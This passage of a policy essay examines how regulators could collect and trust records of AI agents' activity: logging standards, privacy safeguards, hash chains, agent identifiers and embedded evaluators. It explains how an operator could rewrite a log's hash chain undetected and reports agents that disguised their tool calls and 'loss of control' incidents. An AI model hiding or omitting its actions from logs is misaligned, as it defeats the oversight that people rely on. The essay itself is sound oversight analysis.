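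Operators could keep more detail where the risk is higher. Chan and colleagues favour limiting collection according to the risk of an agent's activities or the field it works in. The bookkeeping agent's operator might keep full logs of sessions with a payment above €5,000 and only totals for the rest. Those logs should cover the whole session, because the visit to the forged website looks harmless by itself but explains the payment. However, someone has to recognise the risk in advance. If a fraudster sent invoices for €400, the operator would keep only totals for those sessions.

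Keeping every log for a short time would help, although 30 days could have been too short in the Medicare case.

A regulator could also send questions to operators instead of collecting their logs. For example, it could ask how many agents paid an account on the day they first saw it, counting only accounts that a customer later reported as false. The operator would search its own records and return a count, such as 12, in confidence. Minimum group sizes matter most for published figures. A regulator with a duty of secrecy can reasonably see counts for smaller groups, as long as it doesn't publish them.

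Targeted questions work only if the regulator knows what to ask, and harmless answers can be harmful when combined. Anthropic gives the example of a cluster of 100 conversations in which 70 per cent show low frustration and 29 per cent medium. The system hides the last category because it is too small, but anyone can work out that it contains one conversation. Someone therefore has to consider each new question together with all the earlier ones.

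An independent custodian could collect the data without exposing users. Chan and colleagues mention data trusts, in which users or their accountable representatives decide how others may use the data. Anthropic's pilot is only a partial model. The outside researchers never saw a conversation, but users were still exposed to Anthropic, which held the data, reviewed every cluster and had the final say on what to share.

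Anthropic found the pilot's privacy precautions slow and resource-intensive, and errors in Claude's labels were hard to catch because nobody could read the underlying conversations. A custodian that collected copies of all the logs would create a new target for thieves and governments. It would be safer to leave the logs with the operators and have the custodian approve the questions they are used to answer.

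Once an investigation focuses on a particular person, statistics are not enough. Chan and colleagues' safeguards for identifiable records then apply, requiring either a compelling need or an outside adjudicator's approval. Investigators could delay the need for identifiable records by starting with pseudonyms and comparison statements like those Xu and colleagues tested. *When Agents Act Unwatched* similarly calls for a way to extract only the evidence a dispute requires. For the forged invoice, that might be the payment, the web page the agent read and the bookkeeper's approval, without the rest of the mailbox.

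The adjudicator would also have to decide how long a pseudonym should last. If it changes with every session, investigators can't tell that the same fraudster targeted 12 firms. But a year of activity under one pseudonym may be enough to identify the agent's user. An adjudicator should therefore treat a request to link a user's sessions almost as strictly as a request for their name.

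## Can records be trusted and joined across companies?

An adjudicator can approve the release of a log, but investigators may still find it hard to use. For example, the logs of two companies' bookkeeping agents might both contain the entry "payment approved". At one company, a human bookkeeper clicked a button to approve the payment. At the other, the software approved it automatically because it was below a limit. Investigators who don't know this will treat the two entries as the same. They also need to know whether anyone altered the log after the incident, and which other companies hold records of the same task. If a company runs the agent on its own computer, there may be no other company with records to check.

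### Two standards still in preparation

The AI Act requires logging but doesn't prescribe a format, so standards bodies are preparing two documents to fill that gap. The European Committee for Standardization's draft logging standard, prEN 18229-1 (*AI trustworthiness framework*), builds on ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on logging for AI systems. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) describes a deliberate division of labour, with the international standard supplying the technical specification and the European one connecting it to the Act.

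When Smith wrote on 5 June 2026, ISO/IEC 24970 had just become a final draft and prEN 18229-1 had reached the enquiry stage, when national standards bodies comment on the draft. CEN lists 30 May 2027 as the publication date for prEN 18229-1, about six months before the Act's first high-risk duties apply. A company that follows prEN 18229-1 will be legally presumed to comply only once the EU cites the standard in its Official Journal. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a project page of the German standards institute, refers to "ISO/IEC 24970:2026", but this doesn't establish that the final version has been published.

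The European draft defines an event as a change of state or circumstances, including an expected change that doesn't happen. If the bookkeeping agent is supposed to check every supplier's website but skips one, the missing check could count as an event. The draft also ties log retention to harm. Where harm is irreversible, providers would have to keep logs until someone can identify the harm and trace its cause, which could take years in the case of a biased hiring agent.

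The draft defines traceability more narrowly than an investigator might want. Under that definition, logs should let an authority verify that the system worked like the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. An agent that pays a forged invoice could pass both tests, since paying invoices is its purpose.

Providers would also keep much of their discretion over what to log. Under the draft, they would choose which events to log by assessing hazards, and would keep reviewing that choice. Its general examples of events include sensor readings, processor use and prediction accuracy, but not tool calls.

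The 2025 draft of the international standard, which CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) reproduces in part, comes closer to covering what agents do. The events that trigger logging include users' requests and their outcomes, suspected attacks and human oversight. But the draft gives a data structure only as an example in an annex, so two companies could follow the standard and still produce files that need converting before one program can read both.

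### A proposed record of one payment

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a much more specific format. It is an Internet-Draft, a working paper submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. The draft is one author's proposal, has no official standing and expires in February 2027. Part of the format depends on an identity scheme that Sharif also wrote.

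Each record has 12 mandatory fields, including the agent's identifier and version, the session, the time, the type of action and the outcome. The model's name is optional, although other customers would need it after an incident to find out whether they are at risk.

The draft illustrates the format with six records of a £500 transfer, which takes 1.21 seconds from start to finish.

| Record | Main content |
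|---|---|
| 1. Session starts | The tools available, and the separate program that writes the log |
| 2. Agent calls a sanctions check | The tool, and a hash of what the agent sent |
| 3. Result arrives | "Clear", with the date of the sanctions list |
| 4. Agent approves the payment | The policy it applied, its confidence (0.97) and the model's name |
| 5. Agent makes the payment | The tool, a hash of the payment details, and "success" |
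| 6. Session ends | The number of records, and a hash that covers the session |

A hash is a short code that a program calculates from data. The same data always give the same code, and even a small change gives a different one. Sharif uses hashes in place of the payment details to protect privacy, so these six records don't show who received the £500. An investigator who obtains the payment order elsewhere can check whether its hash matches the one in the records, but a company that kept only the audit trail couldn't supply the order. A regulator that adopted this format would also have to require companies to store the underlying details.

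Hashes also protect privacy less well than the draft claims, because someone can guess the input and check each guess. Suppose a hash covers only the supplier's name and the amount. If the furniture maker has 200 known suppliers and pays less than €10,000 at a time, there are about 200 million combinations of supplier and amount, to the cent. An ordinary computer could try them all within minutes.

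Records in a common format can still differ in meaning. The draft has a record type for passing a decision to a person but none for the person's answer, so two operators could record the bookkeeper's approval in different ways. In a record written before an action, "success" means that the agent had permission to proceed, while in one written afterwards it means that the action worked. For high-risk systems, the draft requires both records for every payment, so a regulator that counted successes would find 2,000 for 1,000 completed payments.

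The draft's guide to legal compliance is unreliable. It wrongly describes ISO/IEC 24970 as a standard on the life cycle of AI systems, and it gives August 2026 as the start of the EU's high-risk logging duties, which the Omnibus postponed. The format still shows how much companies would have to agree on before a regulator could combine their logs.

### How a hash chain exposes an edit

Whatever the format, a company controls the computers that hold its logs and could edit them. A log that agrees with the bank's records is still good evidence, so Help Net Security goes too far in arguing that logs have no value as evidence if a company can silently alter them and can't show that it hasn't. The article's author is also building a product that signs logs. But outside records won't cover every entry, and a hash chain is an easy way to check the rest for edits.

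In a hash chain, the hash of each entry covers the entry itself and the hash of the entry before it:

hash of entry *n* = H(entry *n*, hash of entry *n* − 1)

H is the hash function. Sharif's draft uses SHA-256, a standard function whose result is 64 characters long. The draft also specifies exactly how to write out each record, because even an extra space would change the result.

A toy hash function can show how the chain works. It adds the number in the entry to the previous hash, multiplies the sum by 7 and keeps the last three digits. Suppose the bookkeeper approves a payment of €480, but the agent swaps two digits and pays €840.

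| Entry | Previous hash | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent opens invoice 215 | 000 | (0 + 215) × 7 = 1,505 | 505 |
| 2. Bookkeeper approves €480 | 505 | (505 + 480) × 7 = 6,895 | 895 |
| 3. Agent pays €840 | 895 | (895 + 840) × 7 = 12,145 | 145 |

To blame the bookkeeper, the operator later changes entry 2 to "approves €840". An auditor recalculates its hash: (505 + 840) × 7 = 9,415, which gives 415. Entry 3 still contains 895 as the previous hash, so the auditor knows that someone has changed the log and that the first problem is at entry 2.

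With the toy function, it is easy to find a different entry with the same hash. An approval of €1,480 would also give 895, so the operator could change the amount to €1,480 without breaking the chain. With SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find such an entry.

### What an intact chain can hide

An operator that controls the whole log can also recalculate the whole chain. After changing entry 2, it replaces the old hash with 415 and recalculates the hash for entry 3: (415 + 840) × 7 = 8,785, which gives 785. The hashes are now 505, 415 and 785, and the chain passes the auditor's check. Changing the last entry is even easier, because no later entry depends on it.

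The auditor can detect the rewriting only if someone else holds the original final hash, 145. Sharif therefore recommends storing each session's hash in a separate system that doesn't allow changes, or with a timestamp authority, a service that certifies when it received a piece of data. A regulator could hold such hashes without holding any invoices. At 32 bytes each, the hashes of a million sessions would need about 32 megabytes. If OpenAI had filed a hash of its agent's transcript on 19 June, Services Australia could have checked whether a transcript it received in September was the original.

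A digital signature doesn't solve this problem by itself. It shows that someone with a particular secret key signed the record, but an operator that holds the key can sign a false version too. Lodging a hash protects a record only from later changes. If operators lodge hashes once a day, they have up to a day to rewrite the record of a bad session.

A chain can't reveal an event that was never logged. If the agent visited a forged website and the software didn't record it, the other entries would still form a perfect chain. An entry can be missing because of a fault, or because an agent writes its own log and leaves something out. In the July attack on Hugging Face, METR found transcripts in which agents had disguised their tool calls. Sharif's draft recommends that a separate program, such as a gateway that all tool calls pass through, write the log for agents with a certified identity.

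The operator often runs the gateway that keeps the records and may want to hide a mistake, even if, as Sharif's draft says, an independent recorder has no incentive to omit or alter anything. The draft more convincingly suggests that someone other than the operator hold a second copy, and that the two parties compare their copies every hour or day. An outside auditor would be a better choice to hold it than the operator's own compliance team, which the draft also allows.

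To find missing events, an investigator needs a source that doesn't depend on the gateway. If the bank has 41 payments from the agent and the log has 40, the log is missing at least one payment, even if its hashes are valid.

Lawful deletions complicate the check. When a person has the right to have their data erased, the draft has the operator replace the record with a marker that keeps the old hash, so the rest of the chain can still be checked. The marker includes a reason for the deletion, but the operator writes that reason and could use markers to remove embarrassing entries. An auditor would therefore have to compare the markers with actual requests from customers.

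Keeping signed, timestamped records seems to require only modest time and storage. Sharif estimates about 2 milliseconds to hash and sign a record, and 50 to 200 milliseconds to get an outside timestamp. For an agent that produces 10,000 records a day, signing would take about 20 seconds of computing. Timestamping each record separately would add 8 to 33 minutes of waiting, so one timestamp per session or batch makes more sense. A year of these records would need 3.6 to 7.2 gigabytes before compression. These are Sharif's own figures, and they leave out the much larger files containing the agent's full inputs and outputs.

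### Joining the records of one task

An accurate log may still cover only part of a task. The bookkeeping agent might use one developer's model to read the invoice, then start a sub-agent on a cheaper model from another developer to check the supplier's website. Each developer, the website and the bank would give its own reference number to its part of the work, and no one could tell from those numbers that the parts belong to the same €480 invoice.

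Anthropic has difficulty joining API requests into sessions because there is no common reference. In its February study, Anthropic also notes that developers know little about how customers build their agents, and that many agents now consist of several systems working together for hours. A developer could try to match requests that contain the same earlier conversation, but this would probably split many sessions, because an operator may shorten the conversation to save money and a sub-agent may start with a fresh one.

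The agent operator can best solve the problem, because it starts the task and sends the requests. It could create a random task number and attach it to every request, including those from sub-agents. If both developers and the bank stored the number, an investigator could ask each of them for the matching records. The number wouldn't need to contain the furniture maker's name.

Sharif's draft includes a partial version of this. When an agent splits its work, each part gets its own session number, which the main agent's log must include, so an investigator who starts with the main agent can find the sub-agents. But the draft doesn't require a sub-agent's log to identify the main agent, so an investigator who starts from a suspicious website visit may not be able to trace it to the main agent. The draft's list of handover fields also omits the new session number, so operators might each add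 it under a different name.

If companies' records don't share a reference number, investigators have to match them by time, amount and account name. That may work for an unusual amount on a day with few transactions, but it is much less reliable for a €20 subscription that thousands of agents renew at midnight, especially if the companies' clocks aren't synchronized.

A dishonest operator could give every request a new task number, and an honest one might reuse a number by mistake. Task numbers also help only after an investigator has found one of the companies involved. A bank that receives a suspicious payment from an unfamiliar agent first needs to know whom to contact.

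### Who would issue an agent identifier?

With an agent identifier, the bank could find out whom to contact. Chan and colleagues describe a regulator that receives reports of an agent running financial scams. If the transactions carry an identifier, the regulator can look up the matching agent card and ask the operator to investigate or shut the agent down. This would help close the gap Chocron and colleagues described between a service's records and the vendor's.

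How useful the identifier is depends on who issues it.

| Issuer | What it could vouch for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Agent operator | The customer, the agent and the session | It vouches for its own product |
| Model developer | The account that pays for the model | It may not know the operator's customers |
| Independent certifier | Whatever the applicant has proved | It can exclude people, and checks cost money |
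| The user | Only what the user claims | Nobody has checked it |

For a payment, it seems best to have a certifier confirm that the operator is a real company, and then have the operator issue identifiers to its customers' agents. But an identifier wouldn't show that an agent pays invoices correctly, just as a website's security certificate doesn't show that a shop is honest.

The identity scheme behind Sharif's draft, also from 2026, gives an agent a signed "passport" and sorts agents into five levels. An agent has no cryptographic identity at level 0 and a key that nobody else has confirmed at level 1. A "Trust Authority" issues the passport at level 2, and the agent and the service verify each other at level 3. Level 4 adds continuous monitoring and a check that nobody has withdrawn the passport. The draft calls these "trust levels", but they mostly measure confidence in the agent's identity.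 It also leaves open who the Trust Authority would be, which may be the hardest question for governments.

### Forged, missing and permanent identifiers

If an identifier is only a line of text, anyone can copy it. A fraudster's agent could use the furniture maker's identifier, and the furniture maker would be questioned about what that agent did. A signature makes this harder. The bank sends a new random number, and the agent's signing software signs it together with the payment order. The bank then checks the signature against the public key in the agent's passport. A fraudster who copies the signature can't reuse it, because the bank sends a different number each time.

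This works only while the key remains secret. Agents sometimes copy passwords and keys into their messages, so Help Net Security recommends a signing key that the agent doesn't hold. A bank also needs a quick way to learn that an operator has cancelled a stolen key. The draft's definitions include that check only at level 4.

A valid signature doesn't show that the software behind it is unchanged, because the operator could switch to an untested model and keep the same key. Chan and colleagues suggest using methods from software attestation, in which a computer supplies cryptographic evidence of the program it is running. A bank would still have to decide which versions to accept, and agents change often.

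Users can leave the identifier out and let the agent log in as they would themselves. A payment without an identifier may therefore still come from an agent, so counting identifiers gives only a minimum number of agent payments. The count could also rise suddenly because a popular operator started marking its payments, even if agents' behavior hadn't changed.

A permanent identifier also makes tracking easy. Sharif's draft recommends one that stays the same when the agent restarts, which helps an investigator follow a faulty agent. But if the furniture maker's owner uses one agent for everything, her clinic, lawyer and airline would all see the same identifier and could combine their records about her.

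An agent could use a different identifier for each service, with the operator keeping the list that connects them. The clinic and the airline then couldn't match their records by identifier, but an investigator with an adjudicator's approval could ask the operator to match them. The drawback is that investigators would again depend on the operator to keep the list honestly. For the most serious actions, such as large transfers, a certifier could hold a second copy, although that copy would attract thieves.

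### Agents that people run themselves

Many developers publish models that anyone can download. The furniture maker could install one, connect it to the company mailbox and bank account, and run a bookkeeping agent without an agent operator. Chan and colleagues warn that a criminal might do the same to avoid detection.

A 2024 paper said operators would probably account for a substantial share of agent activity, because the most capable models were available only through companies and hosted services were more convenient. The paper gave no measurement of this share, which may have changed since.

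An agent without an operator may still have a log, because popular software for building agents already records some of what they do. But the user holds the only copy and may be the person under investigation. Lodging a hash of the log with someone else would help here too (the furniture maker's agent could send one to the accountant every evening, for example), but nobody can force a fraudster to do this.

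The table compares the outside records of a payment under different arrangements.

| How the agent runs | Compute provider | Bank |
|---|---|---|
| Through an agent operator | The operator's account and hardware use | The order and the account it came from |
| Downloaded model on a rented server | The furniture maker's account and hardware use | The same |
| Downloaded model on the furniture maker's computer | No record, because there is no provider | The same |

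The bank's view barely changes, but the compute provider can lose its view entirely. If the agent only sorts files on the furniture maker's own computer, neither company has any record of it.

### What compute providers could see

Compute providers are most useful for spotting large deployments of agents. One person running 50,000 agents can do much more damage than someone running a single agent, and running that many takes a lot of hardware. Renting hardware is usually cheaper than buying it, so large deployments are likely to involve a provider. Chan and colleagues suggest that a provider that recognises such a deployment could ask the customer for proof that it has set up identifiers, monitoring or logs.

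Recognising the deployment is the difficult part, because providers typically can't see customers' data. To a provider, a company that runs 50,000 agents may look much like one that runs a busy chatbot or translates books.

Suppose 500 of a provider's 10,000 large customers run agents, and the provider develops a test to identify them from power use and network traffic. The test identifies 90 per cent of the customers with agents and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the others. It would flag 450 customers correctly and 950 wrongly, so about two thirds of the flagged customers would have no agents. These figures are invented, but the problem will exist whenever most large customers do not run agents.

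The provider could do better by inspecting customers' programs and data, but this would bring the surveillance and security risks described earlier. One mitigation Chan and colleagues list is more openness about what providers collect and what governments request from them.

It would cost less to ask customers who rent more than a certain amount of hardware to declare whether they run agents and to keep proof of their safeguards. A bank or software company has good reasons to answer truthfully, but a criminal could lie or divide the work among ten providers, each of which would see an ordinary customer. A regulator would therefore learn something about large, legitimate users who have no operator, but little about deliberate misuse. Declarations would also miss the furniture maker, whose single agent needs far too little hardware to reach any sensible threshold.

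### What tool providers could ask for

Tool providers have an advantage because agents need them to do certain things, no matter who runs the agents. A bank can't see the furniture maker's instructions to its agent, but it can decide which payments to accept. Chan and colleagues propose that such services could require an identifier or proof of other safeguards before giving an agent access. For example, a bank might let any agent read a balance but accept payment orders only from agents with a certified identity.

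It could also require a hash of the agent's log with each payment order. The bank would learn nothing about the invoice, but if the payment later led to a dispute, the furniture maker would have to produce a log that matched the hash. This would extend the protection of a lodged hash to agents without an operator. The hash would not prove that the log was complete, and the agent's software would have to support producing one.

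An agent could get around such rules by using the bank's ordinary website. Chan and colleagues expect many users to still prefer the official connection for software because it is simpler and more efficient. That seems likely for businesses with nothing to hide, but less likely if the official connection requires certificates and hashes while the website requires only a password. Each new requirement could therefore push some agents to the website, where they would be harder to observe.

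Services could try to detect agents that imitate people, but their detection methods have to improve as agents do. Services could instead require proof of a human's identity for dangerous actions, as banks already do when they check new customers. But an agent might present stolen or forged documents, and honest customers would have to hand over more personal information. Chan and colleagues leave open whether people could prove that they are human without revealing who they are.

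Some agent tools also have no provider that could act as a gatekeeper. An MCP server that edits files may run entirely on the user's computer, and its author may be a volunteer who never sees anyone use it.

Refusing every agent without an identifier would burden people with good reasons to run their own, such as a law firm that won't send clients' papers to an outside company. Chan and colleagues suggest a milder alternative, taking safeguards into account when deciding a user's legal liability. They compare this to American health privacy rules, under which good practice can reduce fines. If the furniture maker's agent sent a customer's deposit to a stranger, a court could treat the company more leniently for having used an identifier and kept a reliable log.

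This would give ordinary businesses a reason to keep records without excluding anyone. It would have no effect on a fraudster who never expects to face a court, so banks, and laboratories that handle dangerous materials, would still need to refuse some requests from agents they can't identify.

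## Who should receive the data, and how would they change a decision?

A single log can settle a dispute about one payment, but a regulator deciding what agents may do across a market needs information from many companies. These companies can publish figures voluntarily, or the law can require them to report to an authority. They can also keep the data and answer the authority's specific queries, or let independent auditors or researchers inspect their records.

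| Arrangement | Who chooses the questions | Who can check the answers | Main cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary publication | The company | Usually nobody outside it | The company's own analysts | Awkward results stay unpublished |
| Mandatory reports | Lawmakers or the authority, in advance | The authority, if it can see the underlying records | Every company files, and someone has to read it all | Companies look for fewer problems |
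| Answers to queries | The authority, case by case | The authority, through audits or another company's records | Skilled staff on both sides | The authority asks the wrong question, or the company searches badly |
| Inspection | The inspector, within agreed terms | The inspector, while the public sees only the report | Months of specialists' time | The company limits access or pays the inspector |

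Voluntary publication is the quickest option to start, and most of what outsiders know about customers' use of agents comes from it. Companies can also share data regularly. Stein and colleagues note that British payment companies already send aggregated data to the Office for National Statistics. But they warn that this kind of cooperation depends on goodwill, and the companies that share the most may not be typical.

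Outside readers can also easily miss mistakes in a published report. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied partly on a staff survey to argue that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026), which reviewed the report with access to non-public material, found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also thought the survey was too small and crude to support the conclusion, but agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence.

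A legal duty to supply data also covers companies that would rather publish nothing. The UK's Digital Economy Act 2017, for example, lets the statistics office require businesses to supply specific data. But someone has to choose the questions in advance, and a form about payments won't reveal a biased hiring agent. An authority could instead send queries for the company to run on its own data. The queries can change as a problem develops, and users' data stay where they are. But because the company does the searching, the authority needs the right to audit some of the answers or a second source to compare them with.

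### Why pilots report to NASA

In 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport near Washington misunderstood a clearance, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other airlines. Six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake in the same place, and all 92 people on board died.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then invited pilots to report near misses, but it could also suspend their licences. In 1976 it handed the job of receiving the reports to NASA, which has no power to punish pilots. NASA removes the details that identify people and alerts the FAA to hazards. FAA rules forbid the agency to use a report in a case against a pilot, unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. If a pilot breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days, the FAA will usually also waive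 the penalty, even if it learns of the violation from another source.

In this documented case, the FAA decided that it was the wrong organisation to receive the data. After the crash, it also clarified its rules on when pilots may descend, a change that United's near miss could have prompted six weeks earlier.

A similar body could collect near misses from agent operators and share the hazards without naming anyone. But a pilot usually knows that a flight nearly went wrong and has a licence to lose, so protection from penalties is a strong reason to report. The furniture maker's bookkeeper may never notice that her agent almost paid a stranger. The operator may notice, but it also worries about lawsuits and lost customers, and a regulator's promise not to penalize it wouldn't prevent those. Voluntary reports also can't provide an incident rate, because nobody knows how many near misses go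 unreported.

### Large traders in futures markets

The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) requires brokers and clearing firms to report the positions of each account above a set size every day, so that it can add up a trader's holdings across accounts. It can also order a trader to explain a position.

These reports have helped the CFTC write rules. When it proposed limits on speculative positions in 2013 and again in 2016, it used the reports to count how many traders had come close to the proposed limits or exceeded them. It adopted final limits in 2020. A payments regulator would want the same kind of count before setting an approval limit for agents.

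Banks could fill the brokers' role for payments, although they can't always tell whether an agent placed an order. The comparison is much weaker for other work, because tool calls aren't interchangeable the way wheat contracts are.

### A blood thinner and a misleading pile of reports

Drug companies must tell the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about serious and unexpected side effects within 15 days, and doctors and patients can report voluntarily. After the FDA approved the blood thinner dabigatran in 2010, it received many reports of serious bleeding. These didn't show whether dabigatran was worse than warfarin, the older alternative, because doctors may report more problems with a new drug and the reports didn't include how many patients were taking each drug.

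The FDA therefore sent a query through the pilot version of its Sentinel system. Health insurers and medical groups ran the FDA's analysis on their own patients' records and returned only summary figures. In 2012, the FDA announced that new users of dabigatran didn't appear to bleed more often than new users of warfarin, and it didn't change its advice to doctors.

The first answer was incomplete. A 2014 FDA study of more than 134,000 Medicare patients better accounted for differences between the two groups. It found fewer strokes and deaths with dabigatran, but more bleeding in the stomach and intestines. A query that compares approved and unapproved payments by agents could mislead in the same way if it doesn't account for other differences between them.

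The insurers in Sentinel also didn't sell dabigatran, whereas an agent operator that counts its own agent's errors has a stake in the result. That is a good reason to send some queries to banks instead. A drug also stays the same for years, while an operator may change an agent's model or tools every few weeks, so last quarter's error rate may not apply to the current agent.

### What the embedded evaluators can see

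In 2026, AI companies began trying embedded evaluation, a form of inspection in which outside researchers work inside a company for weeks or months. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to "ongoing, employee-like access" for such a team. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes him comparing the role to that of supervisors who work inside banks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same access. Both companies then signed a voluntary White House accord that includes a pledge to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

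Anthropic announced on 15 October that METR's access had begun (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The terms vary a great deal, according to Reuters (*Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*) and the announcements collected in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

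| Evaluator and company | Latest reported status | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff have access to internal systems | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Reviewing one chapter of a risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| Accenture's AI business, Faculty, at Anthropic | Early stage | More limited access and publication rights than METR |
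| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Agreement for six staff to work there for four months | Restrictions on talking to employees and publishing what they say |
| METR at OpenAI | Agreement for a first assessment | Covers one large training run |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks, due to start in early December | Can't publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Agreement to analyse models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

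The evaluators at Anthropic can't look at customers' data, and OpenAI says its first assessments focus on training and internal use. A payments regulator therefore can't expect evaluators at either company to work out how often the furniture maker's agent, or anyone else's, pays the wrong account. They are better placed to examine incidents that began inside companies, like those of summer 2026. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. If evaluators inside the company can talk to staff, they might also find out who received a warning and how those people responded.

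It is unclear how freely OpenAI's assessors can get information from its employees. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, says that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. They can publish what employees tell them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently, but they can say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something.

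OpenAI replies that there are no standards yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. But Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. The programme so far falls short of what Altman promised in September.

A METR study published in November, which Anthropic says is separate from its embedded-evaluator commitment, gives a better idea of what inspection can achieve. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. It also compared the company's public August risk report with a private version and other internal data. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR found that the public report "overall understates"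 the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold, which readers could not have tested from the public report alone.

They can't fully check METR either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up. Those are plausible reasons to withhold the details from competitors, but not from a public authority with a duty of secrecy. Transluce's arrangement doesn't include such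 an authority. Transluce's unredacted findings will go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

Inspection on this scale takes a lot of staff time. The METR study took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people eleven weeks and involved about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is roughly half a year of one person's work. Studying fifty agent operators as closely would take about 30 person-years.

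Gyges argues that METR isn't a meaningful check on Anthropic because it has too few staff, close social ties to AI companies, and only authority that Anthropic can revoke. That seems too strong, since METR has publicly contradicted part of Anthropic's risk report. But Gyges is right about authority, and this undermines the comparison with banks, because a bank can't make its supervisor leave, and the supervisor's agency can order the bank to change.

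Payment also affects independence. METR and Transluce take no money from the companies for these assessments, although they accept free use of models or computing. Anthropic pays Accenture directly. The two companies have also run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

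### A hypothetical path from signal to rule

The following example is hypothetical, and all its figures are invented. It combines regular reports with a targeted query.

In January, banks' quarterly reports show that agents order 8 per cent of business payments, up from 4 per cent six months earlier. This growth doesn't justify a rule, but complaints about payments to wrong accounts have risen too. In February, the payments regulator asks the eight largest agent operators only about an agent's first payment to an account. For each range of payment amounts, it asks how many of these payments a person approved, how many went through without approval, and how many in each group customers later reported as wrong. The operators search their own logs and return totals.

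The regulator then asks the banks for their complaint figures. They don't match, because one operator had counted only complaints that customers made through its app. After the correction, the figures for the quarter look like this:

| Size of first payment | Payments without approval | Wrong account | Errors per million without approval | Errors per million with approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under €1,000 | 2,000,000 | 240 | 120 | 100 |
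| €1,000 to €5,000 | 400,000 | 80 | 200 | 120 |
| Over €5,000 | 50,000 | 60 | 1,200 | 100 |

Payments above €5,000 went wrong twelve times as often without approval as with it. If approval brought the error rate down to 100 per million, checking all 50,000 unapproved payments would prevent about 55 errors a quarter and take customers about 1,700 hours, at two minutes each. Checking the two million smallest payments would take nearly 67,000 hours and prevent only about 40 errors, all of them small.

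The table doesn't prove that approval prevents errors, because firms that approve payments may also keep better records of their suppliers. So in April the regulator announces a temporary requirement that a person must approve an agent's first payment above €5,000 to any account. It draws lots to decide which four operators start in July and which four in October. From July to September, each group handles 75,000 large first payments. The group that started in July reports 8 errors, and the other group reports 35. Because each group has only four operators, the regulator also compares each operator's results with its own figures from the spring.

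The requirement ends after a year unless the regulator renews it, under conditions published at the start. Errors must have fallen by at least half, and payments just under €5,000 must not have become so much more common that people seem to be splitting invoices to avoid approval. By the review date, some operators may have software that checks a new account number against a verified record of the supplier. If their error rates are as low as those of operators using human approval, the regulator can accept the software check and let the requirement lapse.

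### If an honest report leads to a penalty

Stein and colleagues warn that a company expecting a penalty for every error it finds has a reason to stop looking. In November, California sued OpenAI, and according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The state may have good grounds for the suit, but other companies will notice that a list of known incidents can be used against the company that has it.

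Employees may also be afraid to speak. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If that is true, evaluators will learn less from interviews, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

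Protected reporting is the best available reply, and the aviation rules show how it could work. A regulator could promise not to penalise an operator for a near miss that it reports within ten days, and penalise only hiding incidents, falsifying records or ignoring a known fault. The protection would also have to cover employees who report directly to the authority or an evaluator. It shouldn't cover deliberate misconduct or remove a victim's right to compensation.

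Confidentiality protections for companies can go too far. Stein and colleagues note that where governments have offered companies full confidentiality, commercial interests have sometimes conflicted with public safety. Eurasia Review suggests pairing confidential technical reports with public summaries of what happened, how serious it was and what the organisation did to prevent a repeat. Customers could then learn about a fault without the publication of details that would help criminals exploit it.

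Companies may also manipulate the figures once penalties depend on them. If regulators punish high error rates, an operator can make it harder to complain, or record an automatic approval as a human one. A regulator can reduce this by getting the most important number from someone with less to gain. In the example, the banks' complaint records exposed the undercount. The regulator can also vary its queries so that operators can't prepare for a single number. These measures don't work when an operator and a customer both want to hide something, so the regulator would still need to inspect some logs.

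### Small authorities and small companies

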